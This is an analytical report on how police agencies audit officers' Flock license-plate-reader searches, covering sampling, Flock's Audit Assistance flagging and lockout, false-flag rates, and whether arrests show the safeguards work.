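The mayor's audit took about a month, which would have given a single full-time reviewer five seconds for each search. The department may have used a team or software, but probably no one opened a case file for most of the searches.

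Atlanta police concluded that 99.93% of the searches complied with policy and training and set aside the other 79 for investigation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026). Without knowing how closely the reviewers checked the searches, it is hard to treat the 99.93% as proof that officers gave honest reasons. The city stressed that the 79 are not proven misuse. In September, Police Chief Darin Schierbaum expected the investigation to take 60 days, but in mid-November 95.5 WSB reported that it could take another 60.

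A random 5% sample is much more likely to catch an officer who ran many improper searches than one who ran a few. If an officer ran two, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 10%. For seven, the number Cristian Morales ran in Menasha, it is 30%. For 28, the number an officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, was fired for, it is 76%. The sample would almost certainly have included at least one of the nearly 180 searches Josue Ayala ran in Milwaukee.

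Even then, the reviewer has to recognize the search as improper. Random sampling makes this harder because it breaks up the repetition that suggests stalking. If an officer looks up one plate 60 times in a month, about three of those searches will appear in the sample, scattered among hundreds of others. A reviewer who reads them one at a time may approve all three.

A better review would sort the whole log by officer and plate, then check the case files for any plate that one officer looked up unusually often. Residents of Joplin, Missouri, found an officer with suspicious searches in much this way, and Flock now offers software that picks out unusual searches. Some repeated searches will be for fugitives or missing people, so someone still has to check them. Also reviewing a small random sample of searches would give the agency some chance of catching an officer who looked up a plate only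 once or twice.

### Two years of unread logs in Norfolk

The Institute for Justice's lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, produced unusually detailed testimony about how a police department reviewed its searches. Norfolk police began using Flock in the spring of 2023 without a policy. An order that July told patrol officers to log in and use the system throughout their shifts, according to *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). The order's only guidance on acceptable use was that searches had to be for law enforcement purposes.

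The department first downloaded its audit files in February 2025, because it had to produce them for the lawsuit. Nobody there looked at them until May, according to the Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). By then there had been more than 230,000 searches, including several for "protestor identification" that no supervisor had questioned.

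The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote both filings and want a court to restrict the cameras, but they rely on testimony from the city's own witnesses. One witness said that Norfolk's audits now make sure "all of the boxes are checked." Nobody verifies that the case numbers are real or fit the stated reasons. The city's representative said that checking would be "entirely too time consuming."

In a statement from Institute for Justice (2026), Robert Frommer, one of the lawyers, blamed a shortage of staff, which he said makes any review ineffective. A shortage explains why Norfolk cannot verify every search, but not why nobody opened the log for two years. Norfolk could still check a sample of its roughly 9,600 searches a month. At five minutes each, one employee could compare 5% of a month's searches with case files in a 40-hour week.

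Norfolk knew of only two possible cases of misuse, and it discovered neither through an audit. In one, an officer used Flock to try to find his missing cat. The department learned of it from an outside complaint and did not discipline him. In the other, a detective sent a department-wide email asking who appeared in a Flock image, and the city's witnesses disagreed about whether that broke the rules. Nobody was looking for misuse, so the low count is weak evidence that it was rare.

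An audit can also miss what officers do with the data after a search. Under Norfolk's reading of its policy, an officer with a permitted purpose can download readings and keep them beyond the 21-day retention period. According to the Institute for Justice filing, Flock was "not sure" whether it kept any record of such downloads. If it keeps none, a reviewer cannot do the sampling of downloads that Virginia's model policy calls for.

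### When the reviewer is the suspect

Extra staff won't help if the person in charge of the audit is the one misusing the system. The Washington Post reported that in some towns the police chief is also the Flock administrator. Some chiefs have been accused of misuse themselves. One chief in Kansas lost his job after a state certification body alleged that he had tracked his former partner with Flock and sneaked up on her while she was with another man.

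A junior officer who finds that the chief has searched the same plate hundreds of times has nobody above the chief in the department to tell. Braselton, Georgia, dismissed a second officer over his own searches ten months after Michael Steffman resigned as chief. New leadership may have made the internal audit possible, though many Georgia agencies were checking their logs by then.

Larger departments have internal-affairs units, which investigate complaints against officers and depend less on one person. But Tehrangi Chapman, the Milwaukee detective charged with misconduct after looking into Ayala's searches, worked in internal affairs. Prosecutors also charged him with misusing a GPS device. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted putting a tracker on the car of someone he had allegedly followed with Flock.

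The charges are about Chapman's own conduct, not how he handled Ayala's case. But someone assigned to investigate Flock misuse often needs access to Flock, and will learn which searches attract attention. A department should therefore have someone outside the unit review its investigators' searches too.

### Findings that stay inside the department

An agency can also find misuse without disclosing it. According to the Institute for Justice, documents obtained by the news program InvestigateTV showed that an officer in Union City, Georgia, was forced to resign after a Flock investigation. Other documents concerned personal searches by an officer in East Point, which the police chief called a "one-off." Police in Itasca, Illinois, fired an officer for a Flock violation they did not describe, after a news organization asked for records of misuse.

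Departments sometimes have good reasons to delay disclosing misuse, such as an open criminal investigation or a victim who doesn't want attention. A chief who relies on the system may also worry that disclosing one officer's misconduct will lead to the department losing its cameras. Chandler, Arizona, canceled its Flock contract after a police employee allegedly misused the data, and police in Lufkin, Texas, turned off their cameras.

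The ACLU supports logging and expects many officers to be truthful, but it similarly doubts that managers will insist on accurate entries when those entries could create controversy and threaten a tool the managers want.

Departments could reduce the problem by regularly publishing how many searches they reviewed, what they checked, how many searches they questioned and what happened to the officers who ran them. They could do this without naming victims or revealing investigations. Atlanta published the number of searches it examined and the number it flagged, which is more than many departments have done.

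### Audits that caught officers

Some agencies have caught their own officers misusing Flock. In July 2026, the sheriff's office in Habersham County, Georgia, fired deputy Christian Brewer after an internal audit found that he had used Flock to track someone he was in a relationship with. The next month it fired another deputy, Jonathan Thomas, after an audit found similar searches. Both were arrested. The sheriff's office then announced new restrictions on deputies' use of the cameras, according to the Institute for Justice.

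Other agencies found possible misuse around the same time. In Houston County, Georgia, an audit led to the suspension of a school resource officer who had looked up relatives and co-workers. Police in Lynn, Massachusetts, put two officers on leave over what they called "a concerning pattern" in some searches. Henrico County, Virginia, discovered that its fire marshals had access to Flock, which state law does not allow, and revoked their access.

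These cases show that a police agency can find misuse without waiting for a victim to complain, if it checks its searches properly. But most of these audits took place in the summer of 2026, when arrests in Georgia and national news coverage had put departments under pressure. An audit prompted by a scandal can catch officers who never expected anyone to check, but it comes too late to prevent stalking that has already gone on for months. Officers may also start misusing the system again if the department stops checking.

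Regular reviews should do more to deter officers from using the system to stalk people. After its audit, Atlanta began reviewing officers' searches every month. It also stopped letting outside agencies search its system freely and now requires them to go through authorized Atlanta officers on task forces. Those officers can question a request before the search, and the reviewer can follow up with them afterward.

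### What state law demands

Thirteen states require police to audit their officers' use of plate readers, according to a count by New York University's Policing Project that The Washington Post cited. Elsewhere, whether anyone reviews the searches depends on local rules or the agency's leaders.

Virginia's requirement took effect on July 1, 2025. Each agency must adopt and publish a policy that covers training, an internal audit at least every 30 days, and keeping and destroying records. Agencies may set stricter rules than the statute but not weaker ones. The 5% minimum sample comes from the model policy, which agencies don't have to adopt, so a department can audit on the required schedule and still review very few searches.

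Code of Virginia's *§ 2.2-5517* also requires the vendor to certify that its system can produce an audit trail and permanently destroy the audit records after two years. Destroying them protects people named in old searches, but a department that neglects its audits for long enough could lose the evidence of misuse.

State oversight depends largely on what agencies report about themselves. The Virginia State Police combine agencies' data into an annual report for the governor, the legislature and the Virginia State Crime Commission, according to their *Automated License Plate Reader Reporting Requirements* (2026). The commission, which studies criminal justice for the state, also surveys agencies directly.

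About 30% of agencies did not answer the commission's first survey. The plan was to send them a letter explaining the new law and asking them to answer the next one, according to Augusta Free Press' *Virginia police not following new law for use of Flock ALPR cameras*. WHRO (2026) reported that agencies' answers indicated they had shared data with about 800 agencies outside Virginia since the law took effect, apparently in violation of it.

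Nearly all agencies answered the second survey. *Virginia localities rethink use of license plate readers amid privacy concerns* (Cline, 2026) reports that the number without a policy fell from 26 to six, and the number keeping data for more than 21 days fell from 33 to seven. The attention seems to have improved compliance, or at least the compliance agencies reported. The commission's staff could not determine from the answers whether agencies followed every part of the law.

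At the commission's meeting in December 2026, Duane Barron of the advocacy group Justice Forward complained that dozens of agencies were breaking the law while only two people had been charged. In November, Thompson (2026) had reported in *Virginia weighs tougher rules on license plate readers after police misuse* that lawmakers appeared ready to propose stricter rules, while some people wanted to ban the cameras entirely. A stricter audit rule would do more good if it required reviewers to check case files and let someone outside the agency inspect a few of the completed reviews.

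### Review by someone outside the department

Langley told The Washington Post he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or for supervision by outside police. Each would solve a different part of the problem.

A mayor or city manager can order an audit that a chief would rather avoid, and in many cities can replace the chief. But they still depend on police to judge the searches. Atlanta's mayor ordered an audit, but the police department carried it out and is investigating the 79 searches it flagged. In Troy, New York, a police-led audit was supposed to help settle a dispute over how to regulate the cameras. *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (Ashley, 2026) reports that officials instead argued over whether the audit was good enough.

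Most sheriffs are elected, so city managers have little power over them. A state agency would probably be a better reviewer than county staff for a sheriff such as George Oppedyk in Idaho, who kept searching after a prosecutor complained.

A city auditor doesn't report to the police chief and knows how to choose a sample. Giving an auditor access to case files is difficult because they can contain the names of informants, victims and children. The auditor could avoid reading most of these files by sorting the log for repeated searches and asking the department to explain the ones that stand out. If an answer seemed doubtful, the auditor could ask a prosecutor or another agency to read the file.

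Outside police can read the files themselves and know what an ordinary investigation looks like. State agents investigated Steffman, whose own department could hardly have done so. In Brentwood, Missouri, an outside investigation found that an officer had used Flock to track an ex-wife during their divorce. But outside investigators often get involved only after a complaint, and they may sympathize with fellow officers.

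A small town might not be able to afford a full outside audit every month, but it could arrange for a nearby department or a state agency to check the searches run by its chief and Flock administrators. Those few accounts would take little time to review. The results should go to the city manager or a prosecutor as well as the chief, so that the chief cannot hide a finding about himself.

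## Automatic flagging of unusual searches and account lockout

A person reviewing a police department's searches by hand has to find a few suspicious patterns among thousands of ordinary entries. Software can sort the whole log in seconds and do it again every day. Flock launched its tool for this, Audit Assistance, in April 2026.

### What the software looks for

Audit Assistance continuously compares searches with the agency's typical usage and flags patterns that don't fit, according to the launch announcement, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (Police Magazine, 2026). The Washington Post gave as examples repeated searches for a single plate and bursts of searches in the middle of the night. The software also looks for an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers.

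Many of the known offenders left patterns like these. Josue Ayala ran nearly 180 searches in Milwaukee, 124 of them for his romantic partner, according to court documents cited in WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*.

Flock keeps the exact criteria secret. Its officials told the Post that disclosing them would help bad actors avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, because if officers knew that the software flagged anyone who searched for a plate more than ten times a month, a careful stalker would stop at ten and could still see every sighting.

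But keeping the criteria secret also makes the tool hard to judge. A police chief who receives no flags can't tell whether her officers are behaving well or the software is missing their misuse. Officers will learn something about the criteria anyway whenever the tool flags a colleague. Flock could show the criteria to an outside evaluator in confidence and publish only how often the flags were right.

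Eric Atstupenas of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association told Security Management that departments should watch for searches with no case, officers' searches for themselves, and searches for plates tied to spouses, former partners, relatives or acquaintances. Software can easily count searches that lack a case code, but it can flag a search for a former partner's car only if it has a record of who the officer's former partners are.

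A department could supply some of that information by giving the software the license plates of people who have protective orders against its officers. Asad Zahir's ex-girlfriend in Shively, Kentucky, had such an order. If his department had entered her plate, the software could have flagged his first alleged search after the order without waiting for a pattern.

Improper searches can also occur at a normal rate. In Effingham County, Georgia, state agents charged a former sheriff's employee with stalking and misuse after he allegedly used the office's Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks, according to the AJC. He had already left for a job with the district attorney. About three searches a day is normal for an investigator, so a simple check for accounts belonging to former employees would have been more useful than a search for unusual activity.

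Hall County Sheriff Gerald Couch, who lost seven employees to investigations into Flock use, partly blames the company for offering its audit tools so late. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that too many officers had misused the system while there was no oversight. Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel replied that the company has had detailed audit logs since "Day 1." Both have a point, since agencies could always read the logs but had to find the patterns themselves. In its launch announcement, Flock called the older way of auditing "manual, tedious, and reactive."

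### The Braselton chief's search statistics

Have I Been Flocked calculates its own warning signs from released search logs and publicly explains many of them. Its methods show how this kind of flagging works and where it can go wrong, though Flock's own methods may differ.

The site's page for Michael Steffman, the late Braselton police chief, lists 2,707 searches on 101 days. He searched for only 42 plates, an average of 64 searches per plate, and gave only four different reasons. One was "005," which van Pelt guessed might be his badge number.

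The page also has a figure for how evenly his searches were spread around the clock, called entropy. To calculate it, take the share of his searches that fell in each hour of the day, *p*, and add up the results for all 24 hours:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

ln is the natural logarithm, and an hour with no searches adds nothing to H. If an officer ran every search in the same hour of the day, H would be 0. If he spread them evenly over eight hours, each hour's share would be 1/8 and H would be ln 8, about 2.08. H is highest, at ln 24 or about 3.18, when searches are spread evenly over all 24 hours.

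Steffman's figure was 2.71. Reversing the logarithm gives about 15, so his searches were as spread out as those of someone who searched equally often in 15 hours of the day. The table compares his searches with some invented patterns and with searches from the Echols County sheriff's account, which a woman allegedly misused.

| Pattern of searches | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally used hours |
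|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift | 2.08 | 8 |
| One 12-hour shift | 2.48 | 12 |
| Steffman | 2.71 | 15 |
| Two eight-hour shifts that don't overlap | 2.77 | 16 |
| Echols County account | 2.79 | 16 |
| Every hour equally | 3.18 | 24 |

An officer who works days one month and evenings the next could easily have a higher figure than Steffman without doing anything wrong. So could two officers who share a login, which the site uses this figure to detect. A chief may also take calls at all hours. Van Pelt acknowledged that a high figure might only reflect a disorganized shift schedule.

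A low figure doesn't mean an officer's searches were proper either. Entropy measures how spread out the searches are, not whether they happened by day or night, so someone who always searches between midnight and 8 a.m. can get the same 2.08 as a colleague on the day shift. It also can't be high for someone who has run few searches. Cristian Morales's seven searches in Menasha, for example, can't produce a figure above ln 7, or 1.95.

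Steffman searched for one plate 411 times, which is much harder to explain innocently. Van Pelt acknowledged that an unusual case might require that many searches, and argued that the pattern proved nothing but should be investigated.

Have I Been Flocked also scores each search by how far it departs from the same officer's usual hours, number of searches and scope, according to the site's *Search Anomalies and Account Sharing*. A score below 1.75 counts as normal and one of 8 or more as critical. An unusual burst of searches during the officer's normal hours usually scores between 1.75 and 5, while searches outside those hours get a fivefold penalty.

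Comparing an officer's searches with his own past searches works badly if he has been stalking someone all along. The site calculated from Steffman's searches, including his 411 searches for that one plate, that his typical hours were noon to midnight. It then marked about 20% of the 411 as outside those hours, so about 330 fell within them.

Van Pelt said another Braselton officer's page raised even more red flags than Steffman's, but did not name the officer. It is unclear whether this is the officer the town dismissed in September 2026.

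Have I Been Flocked's *Operator Insights* warns that its flags come from incomplete data, are meant only to help someone review the original logs, and should not be treated as findings. The flags are less reliable for an officer who searches rarely or at irregular times.

### When misuse looks normal

Audit Assistance compares officers with the rest of their agency rather than with their own past searches. This comparison can fail in a small department, where one person's searches make up much of the total.

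Suppose a department has five people. Four run 40 searches a month each, and the chief runs 600, mostly looking for his former wife. The average is 152 searches, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread, is 224. The chief is two standard deviations above the average, so software that flags only people more than three above it would miss him.

The rule would still miss him if he ran 6,000 searches, because his own searches raise both the average and the standard deviation. In a department of *n* people, nobody can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average. A rule that flags only people more than three standard deviations above the average could therefore never flag anyone in a department of ten or fewer.

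Flock may well use a better method. It could, for example, compare each person's search count with the department's median, the middle value when the counts are put in order. The median here is 40, and the chief's 600 searches are 15 times that.

The median is no longer a useful baseline once most of a department is misusing the system, because personal searches would then be typical and an officer who ran none might look unusual. Coty Hall claimed that most of the police department in Niceville, Florida, was misusing the system, but his chief denied it.

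Flock holds logs from thousands of agencies, so it could solve much of this problem by comparing a department with others of similar size. It could also set fixed limits that apply regardless of a department's size, such as flagging any plate that one officer searches more than 20 times in a month without a case code.

### How many flags are false

Even accurate software will flag many honest officers if dishonest ones are rare. In the following example, the total of 140,000 monthly users comes from Flock, and the other numbers are invented.

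Suppose 140 of 140,000 users (0.1%) misuse the system in a given month, and the software flags 90% of them, or 126. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 139,860 honest users, or 1,399 people. Only 126 of the 1,525 flagged users, about one in 12, have misused the system.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Users who misuse the system | Share of them flagged | Share of honest users flagged | True flags | False flags | Flagged users who misused it |
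|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 126 | 1,399 | 8% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1,260 | 1,386 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 126 | 140 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 70 | 140 | 33% |

If Flock made its criteria stricter to flag fewer honest officers, its software would probably miss more stalkers too. The last row shows this tradeoff, which is usual when reducing false flags.

A flagging tool can save reviewers a lot of work even if 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. The 1,525 flagged users, spread over more than 6,000 agencies, come to about one per agency every four months. An administrator could check each flagged user carefully, whereas few agencies could check every search that way.

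Flock's system sometimes flags legitimate searches. In McDonough, Georgia, it flagged 32 searches that officers ran between January and July 2026, and the police department found that all 32 complied with its policy, WSB-TV reported. The department was judging its own officers, and it did not explain why the software had flagged the searches, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. The department nevertheless began requiring case numbers and reviewing searches weekly.

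Some of those 32 searches were made before the tool's general launch in April. Unless McDonough had early access, the tool apparently checks older searches too and could expose misuse from months earlier.

Using an audit from Flock, internal-affairs staff in Hall County reviewed 758 searches and judged 85 of them, or 11%, anomalous or suspicious. Some of the 85 later turned out to involve homicide investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest orders, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). It is unclear whether the software had flagged all 758. If it had, about nine in ten of its flags were false, even in an office where seven people resigned or lost their jobs.

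### Albany and Bibb County

About a third of Flock's 7,000 police agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by August 13, 2026, when Flock announced that it would make the tool mandatory by the end of the year. The tool is free, so price can't explain why the other agencies hadn't turned it on. Some chiefs may not have known about it, and others may not have wanted the extra work or the trouble it could uncover.

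Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026) calls Albany the first publicly confirmed case in which Audit Assistance helped identify alleged police misconduct. On June 25, after an internal audit, the city's police department asked the state to investigate. State agents arrested five former officers eleven days later, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers* (2026). Together they face 21 counts of misusing license plate data, and each also faces one count of violating their oath of office.

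One officer faces 11 of those counts and another faces one. That suggests the audit could find even people who had misused the system only a few times, though one count may cover several searches. The bureau credited an internal audit and did not mention Audit Assistance, so the evidence that the software played a role comes mainly from Flock.

The evidence from Bibb County, which includes Macon, is stronger because the sheriff's office itself said Flock's "internal auditing algorithm" had flagged three separate queries (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Internal-affairs staff began a review, and the office cut off the three deputies' access to Flock while they were still on duty.

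On August 10, the three deputies were arrested on charges including stalking and violating their oaths of office. All three resigned. Sheriff David Davis said each case had "a personal nexus" and declined to give details. It was unclear whether the alleged victims knew about the searches, so the software may have found cases they could not have reported.

In other cases, the software's role is unclear. Greene County, Georgia, arrested a deputy in July after an audit found that she had allegedly searched for at least one plate over three months without a police reason, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Many Georgia agencies began auditing their searches after the tool's launch, but a supervisor could also have found this pattern by sorting the log.

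### From a flag to a lockout

The system that Flock launched in April sends flags for unusual searches to the administrator or the department's commanders, who can check the case file, question the officer and suspend the account. The officer can keep looking up the same car until one of them acts. In Bibb County, the sheriff's office had to cut off the deputies' access itself.

With proactive lockout, Flock would first suspend a user's access as soon as the activity met its criteria, and the administrator would then decide whether to restore it. Langley said in his August 13 announcement that the goal was to intervene "before misuse becomes recurring or widespread."

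News reports on the announcement disagreed about whether Flock had committed to the lockout. Langley wrote that the company "will institute" it, and The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* reported that Flock would automatically suspend accounts during a review. But The Post reported that Flock was still considering it. In September, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Flock already required it.

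Langley's words are the best evidence of what Flock promised, and they amount to a commitment. But he gave no date for the lockout, although he set a year-end deadline for Audit Assistance and case codes. In November, his post still described the lockout in the future tense, which is only weak evidence that it had not launched, because companies rarely update old posts. As of early December, Flock does not appear to have confirmed that the lockout is operating.

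When Flock announced on December 2 that it would lay off about 28% of its staff, it also said it would put more resources into preventing abuse of its plate readers and would soon launch its first product for this purpose (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). ABC News reported that the launch was expected within weeks and that Flock had not specified how the new safeguards would work. The product may or may not include the lockout.

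A lockout would work best against officers who search repeatedly. If the software had suspended Ayala after ten searches, he would have lost access within about four days instead of continuing for two months. He would still have had the results of those ten searches, and he could have asked a colleague to run the next one.

Langley also did not specify whether a lockout would stop alerts from custom hot lists. Flock would need to suspend those alerts too, or a locked-out officer could keep tracking any plate he had already listed.

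A false flag does more harm if it locks the user out. In the invented example, 1,399 honest users would lose access in one month. One might be a detective who searches for a kidnapper's car every few minutes at 3 a.m. and is flagged for both a burst of searches at night and repeated searches for one plate. If the administrator is asleep, the lockout could delay the search for the victim.

Flock could reduce that risk by requiring stronger evidence for a lockout than for a flag. It could also block only the plate that triggered the lockout and let a second officer approve further searches for it. The detective would need a colleague's approval to search for that car but could keep working on everything else. An officer stalking his former wife could no longer search for the plate he was tracking unless a colleague approved it.

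Someone other than the flagged user has to be able to lift the lockout. Some police chiefs are their own department's Flock administrator, and other administrators might misuse the system too. ABC News reported that an internal investigation at the University of Georgia's police department found that an IT employee with administrative access had run 85 unauthorized searches. The searches concerned a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife. If the software had flagged those searches only to him, he could have dismissed the flag.

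### Testing the software

Nobody had independently evaluated Audit Assistance by mid-August 2026, according to the ACLU (2026). The ACLU argued that outsiders cannot tell whether the tool catches "95 percent of violators or 5 percent" without knowing how many officers misuse Flock. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told the Post that he welcomed such features but would not let this one replace human audits without evidence that it works. Police have praised the tool. Major Hudson Bull of Fairfax County, Virginia, whose department tested it early, said in Flock's own launch announcement that it makes searches accountable.

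Checking the flagged users would show how many flags are false. Finding out how many offenders the software misses is much harder. In the invented example, it misses 14 among about 138,500 unflagged users, so an evaluator who chose unflagged users at random would have to investigate nearly 10,000 to expect to find one.

A cheaper test would use officers whose misuse was discovered in some other way, such as Morales and Ayala. Flock says it keeps its search records permanently, so an evaluator could run the software on those officers' old searches, mixed in with their colleagues', and count how many of those officers it flagged and how many searches each had made before being flagged. The software should not be tuned on those cases beforehand, because that would make the test too easy.

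Such a test would work best for cases of persistent stalking, because victims and reporters are more likely to notice them. To learn whether the software can catch an officer who looks someone up only once or twice, the evaluator could have volunteers in several departments search for one another's cars, without telling the administrators which searches were staged.

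## Whether the arrests show that the safeguards work

Flock and its investors cite the arrests of officers as evidence that the company's safeguards work. Whether they are right depends on what the safeguards are supposed to do.

Prevention means that the software or another person blocks an improper search before it returns a result. Detection means that somebody discovers the search afterward. Deterrence means that an officer decides against searching because he fears the consequences. If police arrest an officer for looking up his ex-wife, somebody detected his searches, but nothing prevented or deterred them.

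### Flock's argument

The argument in Flock Safety's May 2026 article on misuse, and in interviews with its executives, goes roughly like this:

1. Flock logs every search under the name of the officer who ran it.
2. The logs expose officers who misuse the system.
3. Officers know this, so few of them try.
4. Misuse is therefore rare, and officers who commit it face punishment.

Langley told The Washington Post that misuse is inevitable. "We're not going to change humans, and humans make bad decisions," he said. He said Flock concentrates on helping to catch offenders afterward.

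In an April 2026 TED talk, Langley mentioned a Georgia police chief who had used Flock to track a former partner. Investigators had used Flock's audit logs in that case, and Langley took this as a sign that the safeguards were working. He weighed such cases against the more than 1 million criminal investigations that Flock says it supported in 2025, and called this "a trade-off that I can make."

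David Ulevitch is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock. He told the Post that the 40 or so Flock cases known at the time were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the country's hundreds of thousands of officers. He added that those officers would have escaped punishment without Flock.

By late August, Langley sounded less confident. News Radio KOTA's *Flock Safety CEO calls for national 'compromise' amid camera sabotage* (2026) reports that he told Fox News there is too often "no accountability" in Flock and other technologies. His company's article, however, has a section titled "Accountability Is Built Into the System." Flock did build in an audit log, but someone at the police department still has to read it and act on it.

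### What the logs contribute

Flock does appear to record officers' searches, although outsiders have found gaps and unexplained changes in some logs. But the name on an entry can be wrong. The Indianapolis officer accused of using a colleague's credentials told investigators that the colleague had logged in on his laptop during a training exercise, according to a Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The log would have listed the officer's searches for his ex-wife's plate under the colleague's name.

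The logs are strong evidence once an investigator has them. Stalking cases often depend on one person's word against another's, and a list of several hundred dated searches is hard to explain away. Bakely had no log to show the judge who refused her an order of protection. Three months later, state agents had the log when they arrested Steffman.

Flock's argument is weaker on detecting misuse, because most of the known stalking cases began with a victim's complaint. The Indianapolis case began with a newspaper investigation. The Post used publicly available information to find that one officer appeared to have searched for cars used by his wife and two acquaintances 3,759 times in 10 months, or about 12 times a day. The police chief suspended an officer and ordered an audit of the city's 301-camera system, which exposed wider misuse.

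Prosecutors charged five Indianapolis officers on September 23, 2026, according to ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026). County prosecutor Ryan Mears acknowledged that the Post had prompted much of the investigation. He also doubted that many of the proposed safeguards would have prevented the conduct, and asked whether judges or an independent body should oversee the system.

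Ulevitch is right to give Flock some credit, since nobody could have counted those searches without a log. But the Indianapolis police had the log all along and, until recently, did not regularly audit it.

Some departments find misuse themselves, as Albany and Bibb County did with Flock's software. *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* (Maurer, 2026) reports that an internal investigation in Gwinnett County, Georgia, left officers facing both dismissal and criminal charges. These cases support Flock's claim that logs can expose offenders, but they don't show how often that happens.

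### How many offenders nobody has caught

By late September 2026, the Post had counted at least 100 police employees charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Flock has about 140,000 monthly users, so more than 99.9% of them have probably never faced a public accusation. The comparison is rough because the accusations built up over several years and a few involve other companies' cameras. A bigger problem is that the 99.9% includes any users whose misuse was never detected.

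A claim that 99.9% of Flock use is proper is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the figure refers to users or searches. If it refers to users, the other 0.1% would be 140 people. If it refers to searches, far fewer people could be responsible. Flock says its users access the system millions of times a month. If they run two million searches a month and 0.1% are improper, there would be 2,000 improper searches. The Indianapolis officer's alleged 3,759 searches work out to about 376 a month, so five or six officers like him would account for all 2,000.

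The table shows how much the total depends on the share of offenders caught. As the ACLU pointed out, nobody knows that share. The figures assume that all 100 of the accused are guilty and used Flock.

| Share of offenders caught | Total number of offenders | Share of 140,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 105 | 0.08% |
| 50% | 200 | 0.14% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1.4% |

Audits of whole departments hint at the true rate of misuse, but their results vary enormously. Up to six of the seven employees who left the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, amid investigations had their own access to Flock. That is about one in 20 of the 124 people who could search before the sheriff cut the number, which is far from "infinitesimally small." The rate almost certainly doesn't hold everywhere, because Hall County is known for its scandal, but if it did, nearly 7,000 of Flock's users would have misused the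 system.

Outside reviewers could get a much better estimate by auditing a random sample of departments, including many that nobody suspects. They could also try capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two separate catches.

Suppose that in one state victims' complaints expose 40 officers, audits expose 30, and 10 officers appear on both lists. The audits caught a quarter of the officers whom victims reported. If they also caught a quarter of all offenders, then the 30 officers they exposed imply a total of 120. The two lists together name only 60 officers, so another 60 would be undetected.

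The auditors would have to work without knowing about the complaints. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low. Victims and auditors are both more likely to notice an officer who searches constantly, so the list of officers found through complaints and the list found through audits would overlap more than they would by chance.

### Why the number of cases is rising

The Post's count was 50 on August 2, 2026. By August 13, the Post had confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the count reached 100 by late September. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or more press attention, and the records should look different in each case.

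| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| More misuse | Improper searches per 1,000 users rise over time in departments that have always audited the same way |
| Better detection | Departments find more cases through audits, and find them sooner after the first improper search |
| More press attention | Cases jump after big news stories, mostly where reporters asked questions, and many involve old searches |

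Much of the increase must be older misuse that only recently became known, because misuse can hardly have doubled in less than two months and some of the newly charged conduct was old. The Indianapolis officer who allegedly used a colleague's account stopped searching for his ex-wife in April 2025, about 17 months before prosecutors charged him.

Reporters' work is harder to separate from better detection by police, because a reporter's questions often lead to an audit. In Utah, the news outlet KSL uncovered misuse and surveyed more than 30 police agencies, which differed widely in how they audited searches. If such coverage leads agencies with weak audits to improve them, both explanations will be true.

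Misuse could also be growing, since Flock has gained users and cameras. Flock could help settle the question by asking agencies which searches they have confirmed as improper. It could then publish the totals by month of search rather than month of arrest, along with how each case came to light.

### Whether the officers would have done it anyway

Flock argues that bad actors would behave just as badly without its technology and would be harder to catch. Langley said of the Georgia police chief, "He was going to do this, one way or another."

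According to The Marshall Project, the Associated Press found hundreds of cases about a decade ago in which officers had used confidential police databases to look up romantic partners, neighbors, journalists and others. Some officers accused of misusing plate readers also allegedly used other methods. In Kansas, prosecutors charged former officer Kyle Rector with using police equipment, including a plate reader made by a Flock competitor, to stalk his estranged wife. Investigators say they also found monitoring software on her computer and a camera hidden in her bedroom light switch. Rector had not entered a plea when the Post published its investigation.

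But plate readers make it much easier to stalk someone by tracking her car. A vehicle registration gives an officer his ex-wife's address, but not where she parked last night. To learn that without plate readers, he would have to follow her, get someone else to do it, or put a tracker on her car, where a mechanic might find it. With plate readers, Steffman could look Bakely up in seconds from another town.

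Eva Galperin, the EFF's director of cybersecurity, told the Post that abusers want to seem all-knowing, and that a victim only has to believe the abuser could be watching at any moment. Officers who looked up acquaintances out of curiosity are even less likely to have bothered with a tracker. Langley may be right about the most determined stalkers, but not necessarily about everyone who misused the system.

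Flock has a better case on detection. Its log can show how often an officer searched for a woman, whereas following her in his own car would leave no such record. But officers were caught misusing police databases long before Flock existed, so some of these officers would probably have been punished anyway.

The argument also compares Flock with having no such technology. But a city can keep the cameras and the log while requiring a warrant, a checked case code or regular audits. Even if more stalkers get caught with Flock's log than without one, that is no reason to reject those extra safeguards.

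### Whether the risk of getting caught deters officers

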